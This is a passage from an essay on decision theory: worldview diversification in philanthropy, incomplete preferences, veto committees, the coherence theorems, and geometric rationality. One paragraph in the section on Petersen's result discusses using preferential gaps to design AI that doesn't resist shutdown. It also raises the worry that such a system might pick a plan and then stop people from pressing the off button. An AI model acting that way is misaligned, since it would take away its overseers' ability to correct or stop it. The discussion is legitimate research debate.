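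So he also has to believe that such leads are mostly illusory. He says that, all things considered, he thinks of the plausible worldviews as being in the same ballpark, partly because intelligent people who know the arguments for each one still reject it. Hidden errors could make a lead illusory. Suppose that one of the ten worldviews is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing, but nobody knows which. The apparent leader is then worth about 104 units on average and each of the others about 101, so the five-to-one lead almost disappears. A maximiser would take this into account too. But the lead shrinks this much only because the error is enormous and equally likely to favour any of the ten.

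Option value gives a maximiser another reason to spread its money, though only a small part of it. Karnofsky thought that the foundation's favourite worldview might change within ten years, and he wanted staff and contacts in place if it did. AI safety shows the benefit of starting early. The foundation began funding the field in 2015, and in 2019 it gave $250,000 to a students' side project that grew into MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in the field. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes in Coefficient Giving's letter that he initially doubted that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. But the 2019 grant was tiny by the foundation's standards, and Karnofsky found that most of the benefit of staffing a cause came from one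 full-time specialist with one to three colleagues helping. A maximiser could therefore keep several fields open and still give most of the money to one worldview.

She can also count what the foundation learns as a benefit. If a foundation backs ten unrelated long shots, each with a one-in-ten chance of a major success, it has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. A single long shot will probably fail even if the foundation chose well, so the foundation learns little about its own judgement from the result. Karnofsky admits that this benefit is limited, because the foundation makes few bets and relies on the same people's reasoning for all of them. He adds that variety helps the foundation recruit staff and be useful to donors with other worldviews.

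On an argument from fairness, she would instead give some of the money to causes that matter most to other people. Karnofsky thinks that if ten people with different values didn't yet know which of them would control a fortune, they might agree that whoever got it would put some into the causes that matter most to each of the others. By his figures, the owner does 2 units of good by her own standard if she spends everything on her own cause, and 1 unit if she divides the money equally among all ten causes. The equal split also gives each of the other nine 1 unit instead of nothing. Before they know who will be rich, each person expects 0.2 units without the agreement and 1 unit with it.

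The gain comes entirely from diminishing returns. With constant returns, the owner could do 10 units of good for her own cause, so each person would expect 1 unit with or without the agreement, and they would have a reason to sign only if they were averse to risk. More importantly, Coefficient's donors already know that they have the money. By honouring the agreement, a maximiser in their position would give up half of what she values for a deal that nobody made. Someone who cares about fairness may think she should do so, but maximising her own values doesn't require it.

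Coefficient now regards incommensurability, the lack of any common scale for different kinds of good, as its strongest argument. Without a common scale, an average across worldviews depends on the unit used. Suppose a donor is evenly split between thinking that a human year is worth 100 hen-years and that it is worth a billion. If she counts in human years, a hen-year is worth about 0.005 on average, so 200 hen-years equal one human year. If she counts in hen-years, a human year is worth about 500 million on average. With Karnofsky's costs, the hen campaigns are 50 times as good as bed nets by the first method, but the nets are 50,000 times as good as the campaigns by the second.

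Coefficient Giving concludes that no neutral method can choose one worldview over the others, and accepts that "we will fail to maximize impact by any single standard". This won't persuade anyone who believes the worldviews can be compared on a common scale. It also doesn't by itself determine what share of the money each worldview should get. The 2018 plans had three main worldviews and the current statement has four. Under equal shares, adding scientific progress to the list would have cut the animal-inclusive view's share from a third to a quarter. Shares based on credence avoid this only if the new worldview's credence comes from somewhere other than the animal-inclusive view.

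In practice, Coefficient Giving can't entirely avoid comparing worldviews. Its staff try to equalise the value of the last dollar spent within causes and sometimes across them, and it acknowledges that some budget decisions still move money from one worldview to another.

### Fixed budgets and shifting exchange rates

Nuño Sempere, a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, objected that fixed yearly budgets do less good than they could on every worldview at once. Suppose a foundation spends the same sum on health and on hens every year, and that moving a million dollars in either direction would have these effects:

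| | $1 million for health | $1 million for hens |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10,000 human-years | 100 million hen-years |
| Year 2 | 4,000 human-years | 250 million hen-years |

By leaving its budgets alone, the foundation acts as if a human-year were worth 10,000 hen-years in the first year and 62,500 in the second. If it instead moved $1 million from hens to health in year 1 and $1 million back in year 2, health would gain 10,000 human-years and then lose 4,000, while hens would lose 100 million hen-years and then gain 250 million. Each cause would receive the same total funding over the two years, but health would gain 6,000 human-years overall and hens would gain 150 million hen-years.

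The argument is powerful because it doesn't depend on a common scale. Someone who thinks that the interests of hens and people are incommensurable should still want to do more for both. The foundation's estimates also don't have to be as good as they would for a comparison between causes, since staff only have to know whether this year's opportunities in a cause are better than next year's.

Coefficient Giving uses similar reasoning within global health. It sets a funding bar, the least good per dollar that a grant must do. It points out that if GiveWell's bar is higher than its own, it can do more good at no extra cost by moving money to GiveWell. But even this comparison is rough. Coefficient reports that when the two organisations assessed some of its health and wellbeing grants in 2025, their estimates of cost-effectiveness differed by a factor of about three. Sempere acknowledges that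 such estimates are far less developed for work on the long-term future.

One reply to him is that the waste comes from fixing each year's budget, not from dividing money between worldviews. A foundation with a single cause would lose out in the same way if it couldn't save or borrow. In the example, the health team could spend $1 million of its second-year budget early, while the hen team saved $1 million of its first-year budget. The foundation would make the same grants as before, without any trade between the teams. If each team moves its money between years until its last dollar does equal good in both, the implied exchange rate stays constant and no free gain of this kind remains. Coefficient already does something like this. Reid writes that health funders have the most impact when they smooth their spending over time, and that the organisation is spending faster now because it expects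 more money.

Trade between worldviews could achieve the same gain, but the teams would have to agree on a price, and many deals besides an even swap of $1 million would help both. If the hen team gives up $1 million in the first year, it comes out ahead with any repayment over $400,000 in the second, and the health team comes out ahead with any repayment under $2.5 million. Sempere calls these exchange rates "dangling" because they depend on each side's bargaining position, skill and stubbornness. He suspects that a funder would serve its own preferences better by asking directly how much it values each outcome. He adds that Open Philanthropy at the time had in effect a single funder, who was unlikely to want to forgo such gains.

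A defender of diversification answered that utility has no natural unit, which is why people with conflicting preferences often vote instead of adding up their utilities. That is a fair reply when the preferences belong to different people. Coefficient now has more people's preferences to satisfy, since donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million in 2025. The reply is weaker for a single donor who is unsure of her own values, because she has nobody to bargain with. It would be odd if her spending on hens depended on how stubborn she imagined the hens' representative to be.

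The defender also warned against letting each worldview's supporters judge how urgently they need the money. Suppose the team working on AI risk grows more alarmed every year and keeps borrowing from the farm animal team, promising to repay when it calms down. Separate budgets exist partly to protect the other causes in case the AI team is badly wrong, and unlimited lending would remove that protection. The AI team could instead say in advance which events would make it more or less alarmed, and the loans could depend on those. Sempere worries about the opposite extreme, where no money can move between the budgets. The foundation might then give up more and more protection against catastrophe, by the AI team's estimate, for each further year of better life for a farm animal.

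He also imagines that every animal except one koala has died. A fund reserved for animals would spend its whole budget on the koala. Coefficient can avoid this because its animal-inclusive worldview covers people as well, so someone who held it would stop paying for the koala once the same money could do far more for people.

### Deals between teams

In a large foundation, a separate team can represent each worldview, and the teams can actually bargain with each other. Rethink Priorities' simulations suggested that projects that rate highly under several worldviews are rare, so differences in timing and risk probably offer more opportunities for deals.

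For example, two teams can gain from a bet even if they agree about the facts. Suppose each has $10 million, and both think there is an even chance that AI will advance rapidly. Each team measures good in its own units. The AI team does 3 units of good per dollar if AI advances rapidly and 1 if it doesn't, while the health team does 1 unit per dollar in either case. They agree that the health team will pay the AI team $5 million if AI advances rapidly and receive $6 million from it if it doesn't. The AI team then has $15 million if AI advances rapidly and $4 million if it doesn't, which raises its expected total from 20 million units to 24.5 million. The health team's expected total rises from 10 million to 10.5 million.

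The debt may be hard to collect. If AI progress stalls, donors may lose interest in AI risk and leave the team without the money to repay. Or a new danger, such as a pandemic, may appear when the payment is due, and a team that cares about catastrophes might sincerely think it wrong to hand over the money. Teams inside one foundation have an advantage because its leaders can enforce the agreement.

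A loan can also hurt the lender even if it is fully repaid. Suppose the health team lends to the AI team, which uses the money so well that the foundation becomes more confident in the AI team's worldview. The health team gets its money back but receives a smaller share of later budgets. It would have to charge for that risk, but nobody knows how to price a future change in the foundation's credences.

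Teams can also have reason to limit the damage they do to one another's goals. People tend to eat more meat as they grow richer, so a programme that reduces poverty may increase factory farming. The health team could avoid the projects most likely to do this, or pay for some animal welfare work to offset the harm, in return for similar restraint by the animal team.

### Is maximising too risky for real people?

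The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in *The train to crazy town* (2026), defends diversification without relying on incommensurability. He allows that maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) may suit ideal agents, but thinks it too risky for real ones. People often can't find the flaw in plausible reasoning, and under MEC one bad argument about enormous stakes can determine how the whole budget is spent. Conventional opinion isn't a safe guide either, since it has accepted slavery and factory farming. If each credible worldview gets a share roughly proportional to its credibility, a foundation can take strange arguments seriously and lose only that share if they are wrong. Chappell admits that the method is somewhat arbitrary, and he isn't sure that the shares could reflect the stakes without one worldview dominating the budget again.

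One response is that maximisers also diversify when returns diminish. On this view, a foundation should estimate how quickly returns fall, spread its money accordingly, and pay for research that would narrow the uncertainty, for example about whether and how much animals suffer. Another participant objected that nearly all donors in this community give too little to reduce returns noticeably.

That is true of most individuals, but Coefficient Giving's own figures suggest that it isn't true of the foundation. As it expanded its spending in 2026, it halved its funding bar for global health and wellbeing, so it would now pay about 100 dollars for a year of healthy life instead of about 50. Returns depend on how much money a particular cause can absorb, so they can fall even though a billion dollars a year is only about 0.001 per cent of the world economy.

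Even so, halving a worldview's returns offsets only a small advantage. If one worldview is 100 times better than another on a common scale, its returns have to fall a hundredfold before a maximiser spends anything on the other. So she will spread her money as widely as Chappell wants only if she thinks the worldviews are fairly close to begin with. She could come to think so by allowing for her own fallibility and shrinking the most extreme estimates. Chappell thinks a correct calculation might well favour some diversification, but he doesn't trust people to calculate correctly.

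Berger and Reid disagree on a smaller version of this question. Berger thinks GiveWell's programmes, which are safer and backed by better evidence, add a modest amount of worldview diversification to a portfolio of riskier grants, and that the cost-effectiveness figures don't include this benefit. Reid thinks the figures already include it. According to Coefficient Giving, both supported the $1 billion.

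## A committee in which every part has a veto

A foundation can protect each worldview by giving it a budget. An agent can also protect a value by giving it a veto, so that she makes a change only if every part of her accepts it. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth described such agents in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He argued that they can lack a utility function without wasting anything, and that markets and perhaps people work this way.

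### Four jobs and two parts

Mara works in a warehouse, and from time to time another employer offers her a job. One part of her cares only about pay and another only about free time. They score the four jobs in her town like this:

| Job | Pay part | Time part |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 0 | 0 |
| Shop | 2 | 1 |
| Office | 3 | 2 |
| Library | 1 | 3 |

She takes a new job only if neither part loses. From the warehouse, she accepts any of the other three jobs. From the shop, she accepts the office, which is better for both parts, but the pay part vetoes the library. She refuses to leave the library because every other job offers less free time, and she refuses to leave the office because every other job pays less. She accepts four of the twelve possible moves.

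Where she ends up depends on which offer comes first. If the library is first, she stays there for good, even if an offer from the office comes the next day. If the shop comes first and then the office, she ends up in the office and would turn the library down.

Her preferences are incomplete. She has no preference between the library and the office, but she isn't indifferent between them either. If having no preference meant equal utility, the library would have the same utility as both the office and the shop. The office and the shop would then be equal, but she prefers the office. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), calls this a preferential gap and gives a test for it. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot has an extra dollar added. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost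 wedding album may still be unable to choose when a dollar is added to the egg.

The penny trades that ruin a person with circular preferences don't work on Mara, though. Every move she accepts leaves both scores at least as high as before, so no series of accepted moves can end in a job that either part likes less than the one she started with.

Wentworth also argues the converse, that if an agent has finitely many options and her preferences contain no cycles, some committee with a unanimity rule will make the same choices. The smallest such committee may need many members, but Mara's needs only two. A person torn between two careers fits the committee description whether or not her mind has separate parts, so the fit doesn't show that it does. Wentworth would bet that a full scan of a human brain would reveal several negotiating optimisers, but that is a guess about psychology, which the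 mathematics neither supports nor undermines.

### Why a market can lack a utility function

Wentworth's main example is a financial market, where each trader can refuse any trade that makes her worse off. Suppose a market has two traders, Vera and Tom, who have 100 dollars each and trade at prices set by the wider world. Vera always keeps 80 per cent of her money in shares and the rest in bonds, and Tom always keeps 20 per cent in shares and the rest in bonds. Together they hold 100 dollars' worth of shares.

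They then bet 50 dollars on an election, each expecting to win. If Vera wins, she has 150 dollars and Tom has 50, so they hold 120 + 10 = 130 dollars in shares. If Tom wins, they hold 40 + 30 = 70. An observer who treated the pair as a single investor would see the same prices and the same total wealth in both cases, but different holdings. No utility function over holdings explains that difference, unless the investor is indifferent between the two portfolios.

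The missing fact is how the wealth is divided, which depends on past trades. The pair has no preference between the two divisions, because whoever won the bet would veto giving the money back. If Vera and Tom kept the same proportion of their wealth in shares, the bet wouldn't affect their joint holdings, and one utility function could describe them both.

Hidden memory can make a single person look inconsistent in the same way. Wentworth imagines a person who prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. The conflict disappears once the observer counts the route as part of the outcome.

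### A contract between the parts

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argued that a veto committee does miss gains, and that its parts have a reason to sign a contract to collect them. He credits the objection to Nate Soares, who wrote up an earlier argument with Wentworth as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*.

Mara won't move from the shop to the library, or from the library to the office, although both parts of her prefer the office to the shop. If each part gave up one veto, both might gain.

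Suppose Mara's first offer is equally likely to come from the shop or the library, and she takes it. She then gets one last offer, with a 60 per cent chance that it comes from the office and a 20 per cent chance each for the library and the shop. The pay part could give up its veto on moving from the shop to the library if the time part gave up its veto on moving from the library to the office. But the second move would be three times as likely as the first, and the time part would lose on average. Wentworth and Lorell therefore add a lottery in which Mara rolls a die before the first offer arrives, and the time part gives up its veto only if she rolls a one or a two.

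| Arrangement | Ends in shop | Ends in library | Ends in office | Average pay score | Average time score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both vetoes stay | 20% | 50% | 30% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Each part gives up one veto | 10% | 30% | 60% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| The die decides for the time part | 10% | 50% | 40% | 1.9 | 2.4 |

The die produces as many moves into the library as out of it, so its only overall effect is to shift a 10 per cent chance from the shop to the office, which both parts want. They still have to bargain over the odds, since both gain at any probability between a sixth and two-thirds.

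After the roll, Mara has a utility function. If she rolls a one or a two, she ranks the office above the library and the library above the shop. Otherwise she ranks both the library and the office above the shop and never moves between them, which Wentworth and Lorell treat as equal utility. Either way, her choices fit a weighted sum that counts free time twice as much as pay and gives the library and the office 7 each and the shop 4. Harsanyi's theorem would lead us to expect this once the parts have found every gain open to them.

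The contract depends on several assumptions. It must be binding, because once Mara is in the library and the office calls, the time part would rather have its veto back. The two parts must roughly agree on how likely each offer is, or there may be no odds that suit both (though they could then gain by betting against each other). And the library must sometimes hire from the shop, or the pay part has nothing to trade.

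A stranger assumption is that the parts look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they vote on a job. Wentworth and Lorell admit this is inconsistent. They suggest the assumption suits an agent whose preferences a designer or evolution has tuned in advance.

They also apply the argument to markets. Either the traders have already made such contracts, and the market behaves like a single maximiser, or somebody could earn a fee by arranging them. This is a fair challenge to economists who think most real markets have no common utility function. But contracts cost money to write, and traders hide the terms they would accept, so some of the gains from these contracts could go unrealised for a long time.

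### What the coherence theorems do not prove

This dispute stems from AI safety researchers' frequent claim that "coherence theorems" prove an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. If there were such a theorem, incomplete preferences would always be a liability.

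Thornley found that none of the theorems people cite proves this. The VNM theorem is not about losses. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not her preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. A follow-up, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the general claim more precisely and proves that it is false.

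That leaves money-pump arguments, such as the penny trades against circular preferences. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) offers one for each VNM axiom. But Thornley points out that the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so all three depend on the argument for completeness.

That argument, which Thornley traces to the philosopher Ruth Chang, works against someone who fills gaps in her preferences on a whim. Suppose Mara's cousin has the same two parts but no vetoes, and moves freely whenever she lacks a preference. She leaves the office for the library, then the library for the shop. Neither move goes against her preferences, yet she ends up with less pay and less free time than she had at the office.

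But nothing forced her to make both moves. Thornley proposes that she never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Under this policy, once she had given up the office, she would refuse the shop. The policy never requires her to act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she can see the offers coming. If she can't see them coming, Thornley blames the loss on her ignorance rather than her preferences.

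Mara's vetoes already protect her from this trap, since she never leaves the office. But she stays in the shop when she could have reached the office through the library, a problem that looking ahead also solves. If she knows that the office will call once she is in the library, "library, then office" is better for both parts than "stay in the shop", and she can take the library job without a contract. The loss that Wentworth and Lorell found comes from voting on one move at a time.

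In practice, Mara will often know only that an offer may come. She can then compare plans by their average scores. In the example with the die, keeping both vetoes is worse for both parts than using the die, so she should rule it out before the first offer arrives. The better plan requires only moves she has no preference about, so she can get the benefit of the contract just by planning.

### Do the gaps survive?

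Sami Petersen proved a more general result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), building on a choice rule that Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Petersen's version, an agent sets aside any plan she likes less than another that is still open to her, then picks freely among the remaining plans that no earlier plan beat. He shows that she will never accept a sure loss, pass up a sure gain, or have to choose against her preferences, even when chance affects what happens next.

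Wentworth replied that this only moves the problem to the beginning, when the agent somehow picks a plan. From then on, she behaves as if her preferences were complete. Petersen had tried to answer this worry with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict that it will eat, but it could just as well have gone for the water.

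He concedes that unforeseen offers can close some gaps. Suppose Mara has turned down the office to stay in the library, and the shop unexpectedly makes her an offer. She has no preference between the library and the shop, but under the rule she must refuse, because she could have had the office. She then acts as if she preferred the library to the shop. But no number of offers will settle the choice between the library and the office. More generally, if she can rank the options within each group but not across groups, her choice between the best options of the different groups always remains arbitrary.

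Whether Petersen's answer is enough depends on what the gaps are for. Thornley hopes to use them to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down. Wentworth worries that such a system might arbitrarily pick a plan in which nobody presses the off button, and then stop anyone from pressing it. A designer cares about what the system does after it has picked, so it doesn't help much that the system could have picked differently. Petersen's answer seems good enough for a person choosing a career, because she wanted to be free to take either job and she was.

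### What independence implies by itself

*Why Subagents?* covered only sure outcomes, and Wentworth left risk as an open problem. Economists had already solved part of it. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved, under a technical condition on the set of prizes, that an agent who satisfies every VNM axiom except completeness has the same preferences between lotteries as a committee of expected utility maximisers that must decide unanimously.

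Hara, Ok and Riella (2019), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, went further and kept only independence. They proved that the agent still behaves like a group of expected utility maximisers, but one whose members may act in coalitions. For lotteries *p* and *q*, she ranks *p* at least as high as *q* exactly when

every coalition has at least one member whose expected utility from *p* is at least as high as from *q*.

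In other words, a coalition blocks *p* if all its members strictly prefer *q*, and the agent accepts *p* over *q* if no coalition blocks it. Adding the other axioms narrows down what the coalitions can look like:

| Axioms added to independence | What the coalitions can look like |
|---|---|
| None | Any collection of coalitions |
| Completeness | Every two coalitions share a member |
| Transitivity and continuity | Each coalition has one member, so every part has a veto |
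| Completeness, continuity and no strict cycles | One member belongs to every coalition |
| Completeness, transitivity and continuity | One coalition with one member, which is ordinary expected utility |

Majority rule is another special case. If an agent has three parts and every pair forms a coalition, she ranks *p* at least as high as *q* when at least two parts do. Any two pairs overlap, so her preferences are complete, but they can form a cycle, as in the internal parliament. No part belongs to all three pairs. In the fourth row of the table, one part belongs to every coalition, and the agent can't strictly prefer anything unless that part prefers it too. So for an agent with complete and continuous preferences who satisfies independence, avoiding cycles requires giving at least one part a veto.

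These results show that independence alone doesn't require an agent to put her values on one scale. Hara and colleagues note that their theory is especially suited to a decision-maker made up of distinct individuals, whose combined preferences routinely violate transitivity.

If every part has a veto, a gamble can be better than a certain option even when none of its possible outcomes is. Suppose Mara has two more jobs to consider, one scoring 5 for pay and 0 for time, and the other 0 for pay and 5 for time. A coin toss between them averages 2.5 for each part, so both parts prefer it to a certain job that scores 2 for each. But whichever job the coin picks, one part would rather have had the certain job, so neither outcome is better than it. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes that one gamble can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the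 first is better than some possible outcome of the second. The paper proves that, given a rich enough set of options, nobody with incomplete preferences can satisfy both this principle and independence. Mara therefore has to give up one of the two principles or complete her preferences.

### How a veto differs from a share

In the earlier example, a woman divides 100 dollars between her brother's rent and her piano lessons. If each value has a veto over changes, she keeps whatever split she starts with, because any change takes money from one of them. She stays at 60–40 if she starts there, but she also stays put if all the money initially goes to her brother's rent. Proportional division brings her to 60–40 from any starting point.

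Proportional division and vetoes also differ in how much a theory's weight matters. Under proportional division, a moral theory with 1 per cent of a donor's credence determines how 1 per cent of her budget is spent, whatever the other theories recommend. With a veto, it can block a change as effectively as a theory with 99 per cent, but it can't bring one about alone. Giving vetoes to many unlikely theories could therefore leave the donor unable to change anything, while giving them shares would cost her only a little money for each.

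Vetoes and fixed shares can work together, as in Lloyd's property rights theory, where each representative has both a share and the right to refuse a deal. If Kathleen's representatives had only vetoes, the vetoes would protect whatever career she happened to have. If they had only fixed shares and couldn't trade, her health charities would lose the extra 180,000 dollars.

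## A couple choosing a city: fairness between parts and the independence axiom

The woman dividing 100 dollars between her brother's rent and her piano lessons reaches a 60–40 split if she multiplies the two values instead of adding them. *Geometric Rationality*, a series of essays by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant (2022), turns this multiplication into a general rule for agents with several parts. The rule tends to produce compromises that look fair, but an agent who follows it must give up the independence axiom.

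### Multiplying instead of adding

For each option, the agent first works out every part's expected utility in the usual way. She then raises each part's figure to the power of that part's weight, multiplies the results, and picks the option with the highest product. With two parts whose weights add up to 1, she maximises

*U*₁^*w*₁ × *U*₂^*w*₂.

This is a weighted geometric mean, whereas a weighted sum is an arithmetic mean.

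If the woman gives rent a weight of *w* and spends *x* dollars on it, the product is *x*^*w* × (100 − *x*)^(1 − *w*). The split that maximises the product also maximises its logarithm, *w* ln *x* + (1 − *w*) ln(100 − *x*). At the peak, one more dollar for rent raises the first term exactly as fast as it lowers the second:

*w*/*x* = (1 − *w*)/(100 − *x*), which gives *x* = 100*w*.

So each part's share of the money equals its weight. If the weight on rent falls from 0.51 to 0.49, $2 moves from rent to the piano, whereas maximising the weighted sum would move all $100.

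The formula is the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution with every part's disagreement point set at zero. Garrabrant defends it by imagining that you don't know which part you are. A utilitarian in that position would maximise the average utility and an egalitarian the lowest, but both need a common unit first. He shows that units can always be chosen so that both accept the Nash solution. Here one unit is 60 dollars of rent for one part and 40 dollars of lessons for the other. The weighted average is then 1 for every split, so the utilitarian has no objection to 60–40, and the egalitarian insists on it because any other split leaves one part below 1. This agreement gives the formula only limited support, because the units were chosen to produce it.

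The zero points matter more. Suppose the brother already has 30 dollars towards his rent. If the woman counts only the rent she pays, she still gives him 60 dollars. If she counts all the rent money he has, she maximises (*x* + 30)^0.6 × (100 − *x*)^0.4 and gives him 48. Garrabrant admits he has no theory of where the zero points come from.

He also applies this to charity. If a small donor's parts care about the total that hunger relief and cancer research receive from everyone, she should still give everything to one cause, for the reason Landsburg gives. Multiplying leads to proportional division only when the parts care about their shares of her own money.

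### Betting in proportion to belief

The same calculation can tell a gambler how much to stake. She has 100 dollars, can bet on either side of a coin at even odds, and is 60 per cent sure that it will land heads. To maximise her expected wealth, she would bet everything on heads, which would leave her with 120 dollars on average. Garrabrant instead imagines two future versions of her. One will see heads and owns 60 dollars, and the other will see tails and owns 40. Each bets all her money on the result she will see. The 40 dollars on tails cancels 40 of the dollars on heads, leaving a net bet of 20 dollars on heads. The gambler ends up with 120 dollars after heads or 80 after tails, the same 60–40 ratio as her beliefs.

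This is Kelly betting, named after the physicist John Kelly. It is usually defined as maximising the expected logarithm of the gambler's wealth. For a bet of *b* dollars on heads, that expected logarithm is 0.6 ln(100 + *b*) + 0.4 ln(100 − *b*), which peaks at *b* = 20.

When the bookmaker takes a cut, betting on both sides wastes money. If each dollar staked wins only 95 cents, bets of 60 dollars on heads and 40 on tails leave her with 117 dollars after heads and 78 after tails. The Kelly bet is then 17.89 dollars on heads alone, which also leaves her with 117 dollars after heads, but about 82 after tails.

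Garrabrant likes the rule partly because how you group the bettors doesn't affect their net bet. A second gambler, also with 100 dollars, is 90 per cent sure of tails and bets 80 dollars on it. A third has 200 dollars and thinks the other two are equally likely to be right. She therefore gives tails a 65 per cent chance and bets 60 dollars on it, the same as the net bet of the other two. If all three had staked everything on the likelier side, the first two bets would have cancelled out, while the third gambler would have bet 200 dollars on tails.

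If the coin lands heads, the first gambler has 120 dollars and the second has 20, a ratio of six to one. The third gambler should then think the first is six times as likely to be right as the second, because the first gave heads a probability of 0.6 and the second only 0.1. Bets shift money between Kelly bettors in the same way that Bayes's rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, shifts credence between hypotheses.

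The best-known argument for Kelly betting concerns the long run. A gambler who stakes everything on each of ten tosses ends up with 619 dollars on average, but only because she has a 0.6 per cent chance of ending up with 102,400 dollars. Otherwise she has nothing. If she instead bets a fifth of her money each time and wins 60 tosses out of 100, she ends up with about 749 dollars. Given enough bets, Kelly bettors almost certainly end up with all the money. Natural selection might therefore have favoured animals that behave this way, and Garrabrant sees people's ordinary caution about risk as a sign that it did.

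He calls the evolutionary case far from sound and thinks data should settle it. Even if the data supported it, it would explain why people have a habit. They might still be wrong to follow that habit when only one bet is left. His argument from ownership applies to a single bet, but a maximiser would ask why the version who sees tails has a claim to 40 dollars.

Kelly betting is compatible with independence, because a gambler whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth makes the same bets and satisfies all four VNM axioms. The conflict with independence arises when an agent averages each part's utility over the possible outcomes *before* taking the logarithm, as a married couple might.

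### Boston or Atlanta

Alice and Bob are choosing a city to live in for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta. Bob prefers Boston, and his preference is stronger. He also has an 80 per cent chance of a job offer in California, which they would certainly accept. These utilities fit Garrabrant's story if the two have equal weight:

| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
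| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |

If there were no job, they would choose Boston. But they have to plan for both answers from the employer:

| Plan | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, or else Boston | 2.0 | 8.8 | 17.60 |
| California, or else Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |

They choose Atlanta as the fallback. Compared with Boston, it raises Alice's expected utility by 10 per cent and lowers Bob's by about 7 per cent. If they had been choosing only between those two cities, Atlanta would have raised hers by half and cut his by three-quarters. Because Bob does so well in California, the couple can favour Alice if he doesn't get there.

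This violates independence, because both plans contain the same 80 per cent chance of California, yet including it reverses the couple's preference between Boston and Atlanta. A couple who summed their utilities would score Boston at 6 and Atlanta at 4, so they would prefer Boston with or without the job.

The reversal also depends on how likely the job is. With these utilities, the best fallback is Boston if the chance of an offer is below one-third, Atlanta if it is above two-thirds, and a lottery between the two cities if it is in between. For example, if the chance of an offer is one-half, they should go to Atlanta with probability one-third. They then strictly prefer a lottery to either of its possible results, which the VNM axioms also forbid.

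### Keeping to the plan

A bookmaker might try to exploit the reversal. He starts the couple on the Boston plan and charges them a penny to switch to the Atlanta plan. If the job falls through, he charges another penny to let them go to Boston instead. They end up in California one penny poorer or in Boston two pennies poorer, when they could have had either for nothing.

Garrabrant answers that they would refuse the second trade. Boston looks better only if they ignore the worlds in which Bob got his job, and the plan gave Alice Atlanta in return for those worlds. So they pay one penny for a plan they prefer and then stick to it. He calls this updateless, because they act on the policy they chose before hearing the news. He would apply it even if they had never discussed a fallback before the offer came and was withdrawn. They could still work out what they would have agreed in advance and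 do that.

This stops the bookmaker, but it seems hard on Bob, who loses the job and then the city. One reader of the essays thought it more natural to give extra help to whichever part has had worse luck.

The reader and the couple have different kinds of fairness in mind. Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, call them *ex ante* fairness, which concerns people's chances, and *ex post* fairness, which concerns results. They describe someone who would rather have 8 dollars for herself and 5 for you than 7 each. But if a coin toss will give her 1,000 dollars and you nothing on heads, she would rather have 7 each on tails. Fudenberg and Levine show that anyone who cares about *ex ante* fairness in this way violates independence, even if the axiom covers only fair coin tosses.

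Someone who cares about *ex post* fairness might prefer a coin toss in which two people either both win a dollar or both win nothing to one in which exactly one of them wins. Fudenberg and Levine find that no rule based only on each person's expected utility can distinguish between these tosses. Garrabrant's rule uses only expected utilities, so it satisfies the unanimity condition of Harsanyi's theorem but violates independence. It makes Alice and Bob's prospects fairer, but not necessarily the way their lives turn out.

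Bradley and Stefánsson argue in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that a chance of getting something can benefit a person even if they don't get it. They begin with an example from the economist Peter Diamond, in which someone has a single good to give to one of two equally deserving people. Many would toss a coin, although they don't mind which person gets the good. This makes sense if a 50% chance of the good is worth more than half as much as the good itself.

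The usual objection is that a person who wanted to toss the coin once should want to toss it again when it lands. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a second toss would undo the fairness of the first. If the giver tosses again after heads but not after tails, the person who wins on tails has a three-quarters chance overall. By the same reasoning, if Alice and Bob went to Boston after the job fell through, they would take back the chance of Atlanta that the plan had given Alice.

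This is convincing for a coin that somebody tossed to be fair. Bob's job application is different, because nobody set up the employer's decision to share things between husband and wife. Bob may reasonably feel that his 80 per cent chance of California was good luck, and that he never agreed to give up his choice of city in return.

The couple may also disagree about when to decide. Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, point out that people can become inconsistent over time when the fairness of a process differs from the fairness of its outcome. If the couple don't reason as Garrabrant recommends, Bob gains by delaying the conversation until the employer has replied, because the fallback will then be Boston and his expected utility will be 8.8 instead of 8.2. Alice wants to settle the matter before the reply arrives. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that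 fair-minded people will sometimes have reason to avoid information until they have decided what will depend on it.

### Video games in five possible worlds

Garrabrant thinks one person can treat her own desires as Alice and Bob treat each other. He hoped the idea would help altruists stop feeling guilty whenever they took time off. In his example, someone puts two-thirds of her weight on saving the world and one-third on playing video games. She could be in any of five equally likely worlds, and a given amount of work does *i* times as much good in world *i* as in world 1. She has to decide what share of her time, *p*ᵢ, to spend helping in each world *i*.

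If her wish to play is a single part, she maximises

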